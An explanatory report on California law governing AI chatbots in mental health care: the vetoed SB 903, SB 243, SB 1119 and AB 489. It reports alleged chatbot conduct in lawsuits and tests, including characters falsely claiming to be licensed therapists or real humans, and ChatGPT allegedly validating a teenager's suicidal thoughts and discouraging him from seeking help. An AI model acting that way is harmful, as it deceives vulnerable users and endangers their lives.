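# California's SB 903 and the state's earlier laws on AI chatbots and health care

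## What SB 903 was and what became of it

SB 903 was a 2026 California bill on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in psychotherapy. The Legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026. The bill would have barred companies from advertising companion chatbots as therapy. A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives human-like responses and can sustain a relationship with its user over time. In clinics and private practices, the bill would also have required a licensed professional to review and approve certain things AI does in a patient's treatment. Newsom objected that the restrictions were too broad, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026).

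Senator Steve Padilla, a San Diego Democrat, introduced the bill on January 21, 2026. According to the action history in LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), the Senate passed it 39–0 on May 19. The Assembly amended it three times over the summer and passed it 74–1 on August 30, and the Senate accepted the changes 40–0 the next day. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from Padilla's office, gave the Assembly count as 71 to 4, which does not match the official roll call. The final, enrolled text is dated September 4 and went to the governor on September 9. Much of the press coverage came in early August, more than six months after the bill's introduction, while it was waiting for a vote in the Assembly's fiscal committee. *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (So, 2026) described it then as something California "has proposed".

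### The problem lawmakers described

Nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, according to Senator Steve Padilla's office in *Senator Padilla Introduces Protections from Dangerous AI Therapy Products*. Cost and stigma keep others from getting care. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a July 1 hearing, *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), cites research in which nearly half of American adults with mental health needs reported some barrier to care.

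Chatbots are mostly free, answer at any hour, and involve no insurance company. CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) reported that, by some estimates, one in eight teenagers and young adults turns to them for mental health help. In a study that the Assembly committee cites, nearly half of respondents with mental health challenges had used a chatbot for psychological support, and most of them found it helpful. OpenAI disclosed in the fall of 2025 that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week share thoughts of suicide with the program. The company says ChatGPT responds by recommending professional help and resources such as the 988 crisis line.

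The committee distinguished between two kinds of product that users might easily confuse. Companies design therapy chatbots such as Woebot and Wysa to deliver cognitive behavioral therapy, a standard treatment that works by changing patterns of thought. "Entertainment" chatbots let people talk to invented characters, some of whom are therapists. CalMatters described one, named "Psychologist", that presents itself as an expert in empathy and active listening, with a notice in smaller type on the same screen to treat everything it writes as fiction. In late 2024 the American Psychological Association wrote to the Federal Trade Commission about such characters. It argued that people who mistake a chatbot for a human professional may follow advice from an unqualified source, and that laws against posing as a psychologist should also apply to chatbots.

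The evidence on therapy chatbots is thin, though some of it is favorable. In a two-week study of 70 college students, those who used Woebot ended with lower levels of depression. Woebot relied on scripted replies, so the result is a weak guide to newer chatbots that compose their own. Its consumer app shut down in 2025 after serving about 1.5 million people. The committee also reported that therapy chatbots achieve roughly half the effect of conventional cognitive behavioral therapy, a figure it took from a blog post. As evidence against chatbots, it cited a survey in which more than 90 percent of psychiatrists and counselors feared that companion chatbots would deepen social withdrawal, interrupt healthy grieving, or worsen delusions and self-harm among people in crisis. The survey measures professional worry, and these professionals have some stake in the answer. Padilla and the bill's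 supporters said openly that they wanted both to protect patients and to keep AI from displacing therapists.

Three lawsuits gave legislators specific examples of the danger. Two of them concern Character.ai, a service on which users talk with AI-generated characters. The mother of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in 2024 after months of intense engagement with a chatbot, alleges that the chatbot falsely claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. The parents of a Texas boy with autism, called J.F. in court papers, allege that he talked with a chatbot playing a fictional psychologist, and that the conversations made him aggressive and violent toward them and led him to lose 20 pounds. When J.F. asked what it thought of the conflict with his parents, the chatbot allegedly replied that his whole childhood had been taken from him and asked whether he felt it was too late to get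 that time back.

The third suit alleges that over several months ChatGPT validated the suicidal thoughts of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old user, discouraged him from seeking help from his family and gave him extensive advice on methods before his death. The Assembly committee listed this case as pending on July 1, 2026, and gave no status for the two Character.ai cases. In August, CalMatters reported that wrongful death suits against chatbot makers were still under way, some in federal courts in California.

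If the allegations are right, Setzer and J.F. were talking to chatbots that presented themselves as therapists. Raine was confiding in a general-purpose assistant, and the committee's summary of his case doesn't describe ChatGPT as claiming to be a therapist. A ban on advertising chatbots as therapy therefore fits Setzer's and J.F.'s cases far better than Raine's. SB 243, Padilla's 2025 law on companion chatbots, is closer to Raine's situation because it requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

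The recorded problems inside therapists' offices were smaller. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) mentions "a few complaints" about AI in therapy over the previous year. One therapist had used AI to write session notes even though the client had declined to consent. Another had accidentally pasted a client's identifying details into an AI tool, and a third had used AI to guide the conversation during a session. The board expected to receive about 150 more complaints a year under the bill, a 5 percent increase.

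### How California licenses therapists

Psychotherapists in California generally need a license or a supervised position leading to one. State licensing boards, most of them within the Department of Consumer Affairs, issue the licenses and discipline license holders. Psychiatrists are physicians, and most answer to the Medical Board of California. The Board of Psychology licenses psychologists. The Board of Behavioral Sciences licenses marriage and family therapists, clinical social workers, professional clinical counselors and educational psychologists. The Board of Registered Nursing oversees psychiatric nurses.

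State law bars people without the right license from practicing these professions. It also bars them from advertising themselves under titles such as "psychologist", a rule known as title protection. The Board of Behavioral Sciences can fine an unlicensed practitioner up to $5,000. It can also order anyone who advertises professional services without a license to stop, and to disconnect the telephone number in the advertisement. Practicing medicine without a license is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in county jail, or both, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill.

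One of the main disagreements over SB 903 was whether these laws already cover software. The California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association told the Assembly committee that existing licensing law already prohibits psychotherapy by AI, because nobody without a license may provide or advertise it, and that a new prohibition would mostly duplicate the old one. The American Psychological Association's 2024 letter was less definite. It offered a "compelling legal argument" that the title rules ought to cover chatbots, which suggests the question was still open. The Legislature settled that question in 2025 with AB 489, which expressly applies title protection to AI systems. However, AB 489 addresses what an AI system implies about licenses, and a chatbot can conduct something very like therapy without implying that it has one.

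### Who and what the bill covered

Much of SB 903 depended on three definitions in the enrolled text, which GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) reproduces. The first is "licensed professional", the person whose approval the bill would have required. The list has 18 entries and is wider than the phrase suggests. It includes:

- psychologists, clinical social workers, marriage and family therapists, professional clinical counselors, and educational and school psychologists;
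- physicians, if psychiatry takes up a substantial part of their time or a patient reasonably believes that it does;
- nurses with specified psychiatric qualifications;
- associates and trainees who work under supervision, and social work interns.

A graduate student in a supervised practicum could therefore have given the approval the bill required, but a family doctor who occasionally prescribes an antidepressant would not have qualified under the entry for physicians. Educational psychologists and social work interns were added to the list after the Board of Behavioral Sciences pointed out in May that the earlier wording left them out. The list has no separate entry for drug and alcohol counselors, even though the bill also covered treatment for substance use disorders.

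"Psychotherapy services" meant services to diagnose or treat a person's mental health or substance use disorder. The definition excluded religious counseling that was explicitly faith-based and was not presented as clinical care. It also excluded peer support, in which people who have lived through mental illness or addiction offer encouragement without clinical intervention.

SB 903 defined "psychotherapeutic communication" as any spoken, written or nonverbal exchange in a clinical or professional setting that aims to diagnose or treat a "disorder or concern" involving mental health or substance use. The bill's examples included offering therapeutic strategies and working with a patient on a treatment plan. The word "concern" extended the definition to clients without a diagnosis, such as someone who sees a counselor about a divorce. The definition excluded general wellness education.

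SB 903 defined a psychotherapeutic communication partly by its setting, which had to be clinical or professional. If a clinic gave its patients an AI program that talked them through exercises for panic disorder, the exchange would have met the definition, because the setting is clinical and the purpose is treatment. The rule on professional review would then have applied unless the program had federal clearance for that use and met federal health privacy rules. If a teenager at home described the same symptoms to a general chatbot, the conversation would have fallen outside the definition, however much it resembled therapy, because on an ordinary reading a home is not a clinical or professional setting. The bill left "clinical or professional setting" undefined, so a subscription app that sells itself as a mental health coach would have been a harder case. It is fairly clear, though, that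 SB 903 would generally have regulated AI closely where professionals deliver care, and elsewhere would mainly have regulated what companies claim.

### Supporters, opponents and the parts of the bill

The bill's sponsors were the National Union of Healthcare Workers, the California Behavioral Health Association, the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists and the California Psychological Association. Supporters included the state labor federation, the state PTA, county behavioral health directors and Mental Health America of California. The opponents were the business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, the state's hospital and medical associations, the telehealth companies Teladoc Health and TimelyCare, and the telehealth advocacy group ATA Action.

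All of these opponents registered as "oppose unless amended", a position that leaves room for a deal, and some were close to one. In their June 9 letter, *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), the California Medical Association and California Hospital Association praised recent amendments and mentioned only "a couple of remaining concerns". TechNet cited the same shortage of therapists that Padilla did, but argued that requiring a clinician to sign off on intake and screening tools would make patients wait longer for care.

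The state Board of Psychology supported the bill, according to an April analysis by the California Legislature. The Board of Behavioral Sciences supported it on the condition that it be amended, and the Medical Board of California was neutral, according to its *Legislative Analysis* (2026).

The table pairs each main part of the bill with the closest earlier California law. One of these laws, the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, restricts who may release a patient's medical information and for what purpose. Another, Section 1339.75 of the Health and Safety Code, requires clinics and hospitals to include a notice and instructions for reaching a human in messages that generative AI writes about a patient's clinical information.

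| Part of SB 903 | What it would have done | Nearest earlier law |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Barred anyone from advertising or purporting to offer psychotherapy services through companion chatbots | AB 489, which forbids AI systems to imply that a licensed person provides their care |
| Licensed review | Required a licensed professional to review and approve AI's therapeutic decisions, diagnoses, treatment plans, emotion detection and triage, and most of its therapeutic contact with patients | The licensing acts, which reserve the practice of therapy for license holders |
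| Recording consent and data | Required a patient's consent before AI records or transcribes a session; barred companies from sharing, selling, storing or training AI on therapy data where other law forbids it | Section 1339.75, on notices for AI-written messages; the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act |
| Enforcement | Put violations under the licensing boards or another enforcement agency, and let the boards seek injunctions | AB 489, which also relies on the boards; SB 243, which lets injured people sue |

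## What California already required of companion chatbots

SB 903 took its definition of a companion chatbot from SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed on October 13, 2025. SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026, and is in sections 22601 to 22606 of the Business and Professions Code. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, SB 243 was one of the first few state laws on companion chatbots, alongside one in New York, and the first with protections tailored to minors. It imposes duties on the "operator", meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California.

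### Which chatbots count

The statute, which LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) reproduces, sets out a definition with four elements. A companion chatbot:

- is an AI system, meaning a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs;
- has a natural language interface, so that people use it by writing or speaking as they would to another person;
- gives "adaptive, human-like responses" to what users tell it, which a menu of fixed answers probably would not do;
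- is capable of meeting a user's social needs, "including by" showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions.

The word "capable" makes the definition broad, because coverage depends on what a system can do, however a company markets it. Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026), an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, concludes that the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, provided they can recall past conversations and meet a user's social needs when prompted. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), a staff analysis of a later bill, also states that ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots, noting that many general-purpose systems write in the first person, use emotional language and can recall earlier chats. This reading fits the text, though a court would not have to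 accept it.

One of the law's three exclusions covers bots that a business uses only for customer service, its own operations, internal research, technical assistance, or productivity and analysis related to source information. A bank's help bot is therefore outside the law. A general assistant that both edits a user's spreadsheet and consoles the user is probably subject to the law, because it isn't used only for productivity.

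Another exclusion covers video game characters that can reply only about the game. They must be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or to keep up a conversation on any other topic unrelated to the game. The last exclusion is for stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, that do not sustain a relationship with the user and are unlikely to produce emotional responses. A speaker that brings up troubles its owner mentioned the day before could lose this exclusion.

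Several advocacy groups, including Common Sense Media and the Tech Oversight Project, withdrew their support for SB 243 just before it passed, arguing that negotiations had weakened it. Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* that one group objected to the exemptions for games and smart speakers. The final wording, though, roughly limits both exemptions to products that can't hold a personal conversation.

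None of the exclusions mentions health or wellness products. A therapy app that generates warm replies and remembers its users would fit the definition as well as a "virtual friend" does. Woebot, which used scripted replies, would have been a less clear case. The same limit would have applied to SB 903's advertising ban.

### What operators have to do

**Disclosure.** SB 243 requires an operator to give clear notice that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human. An app that is obviously a chatbot may therefore not need the notice. California had already passed a bot disclosure law in 2018. According to National Law Review's *WHEN AI FEELS HUMAN* (2026), the main change in SB 243 is that it lets injured people sue.

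**Suicide and self-harm.** An operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the protocol must provide a notice that refers the user to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or text line. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website. These rules apply to adults as well as children.

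Adam Raine's alleged conversations with ChatGPT show why the protocol needs both parts. His messages would have triggered a crisis referral, but a chatbot can give a referral and then offer advice on suicide methods. The duty to prevent harmful content covers that advice. However, SB 243 sets no standard for how reliably a protocol has to work, which could make it hard to judge an operator whose protocol seems adequate as written but fails in a long conversation.

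**Known minors.** SB 243 gives operators three more duties when they know that a user is under 18. They must:

- tell the user that they are interacting with AI, whether or not anyone would be misled;
- remind the user at least every three hours, during a continuing interaction, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

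These protections are narrow. A teenager who chats for two and a half hours gets no break reminder, and the sexual-content rule does not clearly cover a written romantic role-play that never tells the minor to do anything. The protections also depend on the operator knowing that a user is a minor. *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*, from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, points out that SB 243 does not explain how an operator should find this out. An operator that never asks about age may therefore owe these duties to very few of its young users. Every operator must still warn all users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

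Starting July 1, 2027, operators must report each year to the Office of Suicide Prevention, part of the State Department of Public Health. Each report must include the number of crisis referrals the operator issued in the previous calendar year. It must also describe the operator's protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal thoughts, and for prohibiting chatbot responses about suicidal thoughts or actions. The office will post data from the reports online.

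The law requires operators to measure suicidal ideation with "evidence-based methods" but offers no guidance on which methods qualify, according to Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots*. Even with such guidance, the referral counts would be hard to interpret, because a high number could mean that many users are in distress, that the operator's detection system is very sensitive, or that the service is popular. SB 243 limits the reports to listed items, which do not include the number of users.

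### An adult who talks about depression every night

Suppose a 40-year-old woman in Fresno opens a companion app every night to talk about her depression. She describes sleeping badly and crying at work but never mentions suicide or self-harm. The chatbot remembers what she wrote the night before, tells her she appears to have major depression, and leads her through exercises for challenging negative thoughts, as a cognitive behavioral therapist might. The table shows how SB 243 applies in her case.

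| Duty under SB 243 | Effect in this case |
|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | Required only if a reasonable person would think it was human |
| Suicide and self-harm protocol | Required before the chatbot can engage with any user |
| Referral to a crisis service | Not triggered, because she has not expressed suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Break reminders and sexual-content limits | Not required, because she is an adult |
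| Warning about suitability for minors | Required, but of no use to her |
| Annual report to the state | Required of the operator from July 2027, but her conversations add nothing to the referral count |

The protocol gives her some protection even though she gets no referral, because it is supposed to prevent the chatbot from suggesting self-harm. Hints that she is suicidal are harder to classify. If she wrote that everyone would manage fine without her, a sensitive detection system might treat the remark as suicidal and show her a hotline number. SB 243 does not define what it means to "express" suicidal ideation, so operators have to decide which remarks count.

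None of these duties addresses whether the chatbot is giving her treatment. It has offered a diagnosis and conducted something like a therapy session, but SB 243 would apply in the same way if they had talked about football. The operator doesn't have to show that the exercises work or that a clinician has reviewed them.

If the exercises made her depression worse, she probably could not sue under SB 243, because it allows lawsuits only for injuries that result from a violation of its own rules. She could still try suing under other laws, which SB 243 expressly leaves in place. In the Sewell Setzer case, a Florida judge allowed a product liability claim against Character.ai to proceed, and the case later settled, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

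There is a reasonable argument for leaving conversations like hers alone, though it is stronger for a chatbot that listens than for one that diagnoses its user and tries to treat her. Research that the committee quoted found that people value companion chatbots for comfort and constant availability, especially during stress or loss, and that chatbots often complement human relationships without replacing them. A legal duty that began whenever someone mentioned feeling depressed would also affect a huge number of ordinary chats.

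### What SB 1119 adds for minors

In 2025 the Legislature also passed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harmful behavior such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed it that October when he signed SB 243. He warned that AB 1064 could unintentionally ban minors from using these products altogether, and promised to work with legislators on another bill in 2026.

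That next bill was SB 1119, also by Padilla, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. It is officially named Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the bill. OpenAI and Common Sense Media had earlier proposed a ballot measure on the same subject, but halted it after critics argued that the rules should go through the normal legislative process. SB 1119 built on the measure's framework.

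The final text of *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot and its general duties on disclosure and suicide. It replaces the three duties toward known minors with a much longer list. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with no later date for the deletion of the old duties, but most of the new duties start on July 1, 2027. There therefore seems to be a six-month gap between the end of SB 243's break reminders and sexual-content limits and the start of their replacements. During that gap, minors would still have the suicide protocol and the other protections that cover all users.

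**Determining users' ages.** SB 1119 requires operators to either determine each user's age or apply the main child protections to everyone, instead of relying on what they happen to know. App developers will mostly use an "age signal" from the user's device or app store, which indicates whether the user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or an adult. A chatbot on a website may have no such signal, in which case the operator must meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law. The attorney general's proposed regulations under that law do not accept a user's own statement of age as sufficient, according to Eichen and Leong. A company that identifies minors and keeps them out must publish a description of how it does so, but avoids most of the other duties.

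**Limits on use.** By default, a child will be limited to one hour of chat at a time and two hours a day. Push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations will also be off. Only a parent can change these settings. With the one-hour limit in place, a child would never have seen SB 243's three-hour reminder.

If an operator determines that a child poses a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct way to reach the 988 crisis line or an equivalent, or do both. Lecher reported that operators would have to alert parents when a chatbot detects such a threat, but the final text allows them to offer the crisis line instead. An operator must notify a parent, where practicable, if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot.

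Operators must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from doing certain things with children, including encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, simulating romantic interest, claiming to be human or conscious, and encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. They must also take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from "attempting to diagnose or treat" a child's physical, mental or behavioral health, unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose and is regulated both as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration and under federal health privacy law.

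If the app user in Fresno were 15, the operator would have to take reasonable measures from July 2027 to prevent both the diagnosis and the therapy exercises. An adult would get the child protections only if the operator chose to apply them to all users instead of checking ages. For other adults, SB 1119 doesn't change the rules under SB 243.

**Risk assessments and audits.** Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator that allows children must assess the risks to them and take measures to reduce those risks. An independent auditor must also check the operator's compliance. The first audit is due by January 1, 2029, or before the chatbot's public release if that comes later. Further audits are due every two years, or sooner if a major change to the chatbot increases the risk to children. An earlier draft required annual audits. Operators with less than $500 million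 in revenue in the previous year are exempt from audits until 2032.

The operator must send the attorney general a summary of each audit and post a shorter one online. The attorney general can obtain the full report for cause, but it stays confidential. The enacted text contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on AB 1405, a separate bill on registering AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that the bill became law on September 9, 2026, so the version written to accompany it should apply once it takes effect. That version omits detailed rules on auditors' independence and competence, presumably because AB 1405 covers auditors directly.

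A child who suffers actual harm can sue the operator, and a parent or guardian can sue on the child's behalf. The harm must result from a violation of the rules on crisis response, safeguards, default settings, AI notices or chatbot behavior. For example, a family could sue if an operator failed to take reasonable measures against amateur treatment and that failure harmed the child. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious emotional distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000.

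Families cannot use this right to sue over a missed audit or a poor risk assessment, but public prosecutors can sue and seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a law firm's review of the session, found that the other AI and privacy bills it covered left enforcement to state agencies or the attorney general.

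SB 243 and SB 1119 regulate the safety of a chatbot's conversations, which for children now includes attempts at treatment. They do not regulate a company's claim that its product treats people, so any limit on advertising that claim would have to come from other law. A company could advertise its companion chatbot to adults as therapy for depression and still comply with both laws, as long as it gave the required notices, maintained its suicide protocol and followed the rules on children.

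## What California already said about AI that sounds licensed

California's licensing laws restrict who may claim to be a psychologist or a counselor. In 2025, AB 489 applied those restrictions to companies whose AI systems make such claims. A company now breaks the law if its chatbot poses as a licensed human therapist, but probably not if the chatbot calls itself an AI therapist or offers to help with depression without mentioning any qualification.

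### Unlicensed practice and protected titles

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 2903* bans both practicing psychology without a license and posing as a license holder. It defines practice broadly, to include offering a psychological service as well as providing one. The methods it lists include counseling, psychotherapy and behavior modification.

The Board of Behavioral Sciences enforces similar rules for four other professions:

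- marriage and family therapy (section 4980);
- clinical social work (section 4996);
- professional clinical counseling (sections 4999.30 and 4999.82);
- educational psychology (section 4989.50).

The Medical Practice Act covers psychiatrists. Section 2052 forbids anyone without a medical certificate or other legal authority from diagnosing or treating a physical or mental condition. Section 2054 restricts the use of "M.D." and other terms that suggest a person is a physician.

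The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 2902* lists the protected words for psychology. People represent themselves as psychologists if their title or description of services includes "psychology", "psychological", "psychologist", "psychotherapy" or "psychotherapist", or one of several terms for psychology consulting and mental measurement. They also do so if they claim to be trained, experienced or expert in psychology, whatever title they use.

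The word "therapist" is not on that list. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, the laws on family therapists, social workers and counselors restrict "designated titles and letters", which are probably the names and initials of particular licenses, such as "marriage and family therapist". Reserving the word "therapist" alone for psychotherapy would be hard, since physical and respiratory therapists use it too.

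*AB 489 (Bonta)*, a 2025 staff analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, states that no one can claim to be a therapist without the proper training and certification. This is roughly right for a person who also treats clients, because the treatment requires a license, but it is less reliable as a statement about the title "therapist" alone.

Before AB 489, it was unclear how far these rules applied to software. Section 2903 applies to a "person", which a chatbot is not. The company behind it might count as one, but could argue that it had never called itself a psychologist.

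There were good arguments that existing law already applied to AI. Section 2400 denies corporations any right to practice medicine. In January 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta advised that only humans are licensed to practice medicine in California and that state law does not allow anyone to delegate the practice of medicine to AI. Staff at the Medical Board of California believed that the Medical Practice Act already prohibited everything AB 489 describes, at least where the AI poses as a physician. However, the California Assembly's floor analysis, *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), called it uncertain whether boards could enforce title laws against AI programs or the companies that develop and deploy them.

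### The psychologists' letter

The American Psychological Association raised the same problem with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in December 2024, after the two lawsuits against Character.ai over Sewell Setzer and J.F. The commission polices deceptive business practices but does not license psychologists, so the association asked it to investigate deception. In its letter, the association objected to AI characters that falsely claim to be trained mental health providers, and named Character.ai and Replika, another companion app. Arthur Evans, the association's chief executive, wrote that the matter "seems to fit squarely within the mission of the FTC", as Harrison Dupré reported in *American Psychological Association Urges FTC to Investigate AI Chatbots*.

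Evans's letter also argued that chatbots should be subject to the licensing rule that stops unqualified people from "attempting to conduct themselves in that way", in a passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later quoted. AB 489 applies the prohibition on titles to AI but not the prohibition on conduct, so a chatbot can still do much of what a therapist does without violating AB 489.

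Character.ai answered the letter by pointing to the notice under each chat that the conversation is fiction. A spokesperson added that characters with words such as "psychologist" or "therapist" in their names also have a warning not to rely on them for professional advice.

Harrison Dupré tried one of the service's therapist characters, which had logged more than a million chats. In that one conversation, it claimed to have a license and a Harvard degree, and when asked whether it was an AI, it replied that it was "a real-life trained therapist". In April 2025, the Assembly committee's staff found a similar Character.ai character, named "Therapist", that opened its chats by claiming to be a licensed and certified counselor. Psychologists from the California Psychological Association also tested a chatbot of this kind and reported that it responded poorly to suicidal statements and threats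 of violence.

Consumer groups later took the complaint to the states. In June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), joined by many other organizations, asked attorneys general and mental health licensing boards across the country to investigate. In September, the Federal Trade Commission opened a study of companion chatbots. According to a Senate business committee analysis of SB 903, the study covers how companies approve their characters and monitor harm, especially to children. False claims about licenses are at most a small part of the study.

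### What AB 489 changed

Assemblymember Mia Bonta introduced AB 489 on February 10, 2025. Alameda Post's *Bill Introduced to Prevent AI Systems from Impersonating Health Care Providers* gave the example of a chat in which a character named "Psychologist", writing as "Dr. Sofia", assured the user that she was a real person.

The California Medical Association and the state council of the Service Employees International Union sponsored the bill, arguing that it would give licensing boards "clear authority" over chatbots that pose as health professionals. No one registered opposition, and the Assembly passed the bill 79–0. A year later, the Medical Association opposed SB 903 unless the Legislature amended it.

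Newsom approved AB 489 on October 11, 2025, and it became Chapter 615 of that year's statutes (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 489*, 2025). The law added sections 4999.8 and 4999.9 to the Business and Professions Code. Section 4999.9 contains two prohibitions that work differently.

One is a title rule. Some existing health licensing laws reserve certain terms, letters or phrases for license holders, and licensing boards can enforce those laws against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses the reserved wording. The rule covers the system's advertising and its "functionality", which would include a chatbot's messages, so a company can break the law through those messages even if its advertising is accurate.

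The other, a human-provider rule, prohibits any term, letter or phrase in an AI system's advertising or functionality that indicates or implies that a licensed human is providing the care or advice. Bonta's example was a "nurse advice" chat box. She argued that people who use one should be able to trust that a licensed human nurse is answering. The chat box could break this rule without displaying a nurse's name or license number.

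The title rule in AB 489 covers only words on lists that the Legislature wrote for human professionals. The human-provider rule has no list, and a company could break it with ordinary words such as "our clinicians are reading your messages", but only if the words suggest a human. A chatbot that clearly identifies itself as software can avoid this rule fairly easily.

Both rules cover only a "term, letter, or phrase". The chatbot in J.F.'s case allegedly appeared as a sympathetic middle-aged woman on a couch in an airy office. That picture suggests a therapist as strongly as many titles do, but a picture alone probably does not violate AB 489. Health Law Advisor's *The AI Doctor Is Out* advised companies to remove icons as well as words that imply licensed care. This is sensible, but it goes further than the statute requires.

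AB 489 has no exception for disclaimers. A notice that a character is fictional would be a weak defense if the character then claimed a license, because each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation. A disclaimer could matter more under the human-provider rule, which depends on what the words imply. A prominent statement that no human is involved might change what a reasonable user understands by "your care team", though a line of small type below the chat would probably have less effect.

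### Four things a chatbot might say

The table shows how the two rules apply to four statements when each appears by itself in a chat where the user is seeking help with a mental health problem.

| Statement | Title rule | Human-provider rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a licensed psychologist" | Breaks it: "psychologist" is a protected word | Breaks it: only a human can hold the license | Clearly illegal |
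| "Dr. Lee, PsyD" | Arguable: the letters stand for a protected word but are not on the list | Probably breaks it: the name and degree suggest a licensed human | Arguable, but probably illegal |
| "I am an AI therapist, not a human" | Probably complies: "therapist" alone is not on the list | Complies: the statement denies that a human is involved | Probably legal |
| "I can help you work through your depression" | Complies: it contains no title | Complies: it does not suggest a licensed human | Legal under AB 489 |

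The Legislature had in mind a chatbot that says "I am a licensed psychologist." The statute has no exception for fiction. The strongest defense would be that the chatbot is speaking as a fictional character, whose credentials nobody takes literally. A novelist needs no license to write a psychologist into a book, but a chatbot replies to a real user about that user's own problems.

"Dr. Lee, PsyD" is less certain because a PsyD, or doctor of psychology, is an academic degree that a person can hold without a license to practice. Section 2902 lists the word "psychology" but not the abbreviation "PsyD". A board could also argue that using the degree is a claim to be trained in psychology, which section 2902 also treats as posing as a psychologist. But AB 489 extends only laws against "specified" terms, letters or phrases, and a general claim to be trained is not obviously one of those.

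The human-provider rule is the better basis for a case against a chatbot that introduces itself as "Dr. Lee, PsyD". A surname, a doctor's title and a clinical degree would lead most users to think a licensed psychologist was writing to them. The case would be weaker if the chatbot introduced itself as "Dr. Lee, PsyD, an AI character".

The statement "I am an AI therapist, not a human" breaks neither rule, because it uses an unprotected title and accurately discloses that the speaker is a machine. SB 903's advertising ban would have closed this gap for companion chatbots, because it covered claims that a chatbot is a therapist.

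The result could change if the chatbot's wording were "I am an AI psychotherapist, not a human", because "psychotherapist" is a protected word and section 2902 treats its use as a claim to be a psychologist. The company could respond that the title rule extends only laws against implying that one has a license, and that a chatbot labeled as an AI does not imply this. A court could decide either way. It is odd that so much depends on the difference between "therapist" and "psychotherapist", since many users would think they mean the same thing.

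The companion app in the Fresno example could tell the user "I can help you work through your depression" every night, and go on to give a diagnosis and therapy exercises, without breaking AB 489. The offer describes a service, not who provides it. Labeling the chat "Talk to a psychologist" would break the title rule, whatever the chatbot wrote afterwards.

A person who offered to treat someone's depression with psychological methods would generally need a license under the older law, since section 2903 covers offers as well as treatment. A company whose chatbot makes the same offer might therefore still be practicing psychology without a license. California's hospital and medical associations argued in 2026 that existing law already prohibits AI therapy, but AB 489 does not settle the point. AB 489 regulates only what the words used imply about a license, which is narrower than Epstein Becker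 Green's description of it as regulating "the provision of mental health via companion AI".

Marketing phrases are another uncertain area. Health Law Advisor warned that "doctor-level", "clinician-guided" and "expert-backed" could become riskier unless licensed practitioners helped develop the product. "Clinician-guided" is probably the riskiest of the three under the human-provider rule, because a user could take it to mean that a clinician is supervising the conversation. "Doctor-level" compares the software with a doctor, which arguably implies that no doctor is present.

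### The Board of Psychology's broader reading

*Health Advice from Artificial Intelligence*, the California Board of Psychology's advisory on AB 489, describes the new law more broadly than its text supports. It says the law covers "clinical terminology" and any other representation that could lead a consumer to believe an AI system is acting as a licensed psychologist. Under that interpretation, a chatbot might break the law by saying "I am an AI therapist" and then discussing diagnoses and treatment plans. But the statute doesn't mention clinical terminology, and an advisory cannot add to the statute. A company that received a warning letter on this basis could reasonably argue that it had done nothing wrong.

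The advisory is also inconsistent about whom the law covers. Its summary refers to "any person, business, or organization", while its implementation section refers to people and entities "regulated by the Board", which would ordinarily exclude technology companies. The statute covers anyone who develops or deploys the AI system.

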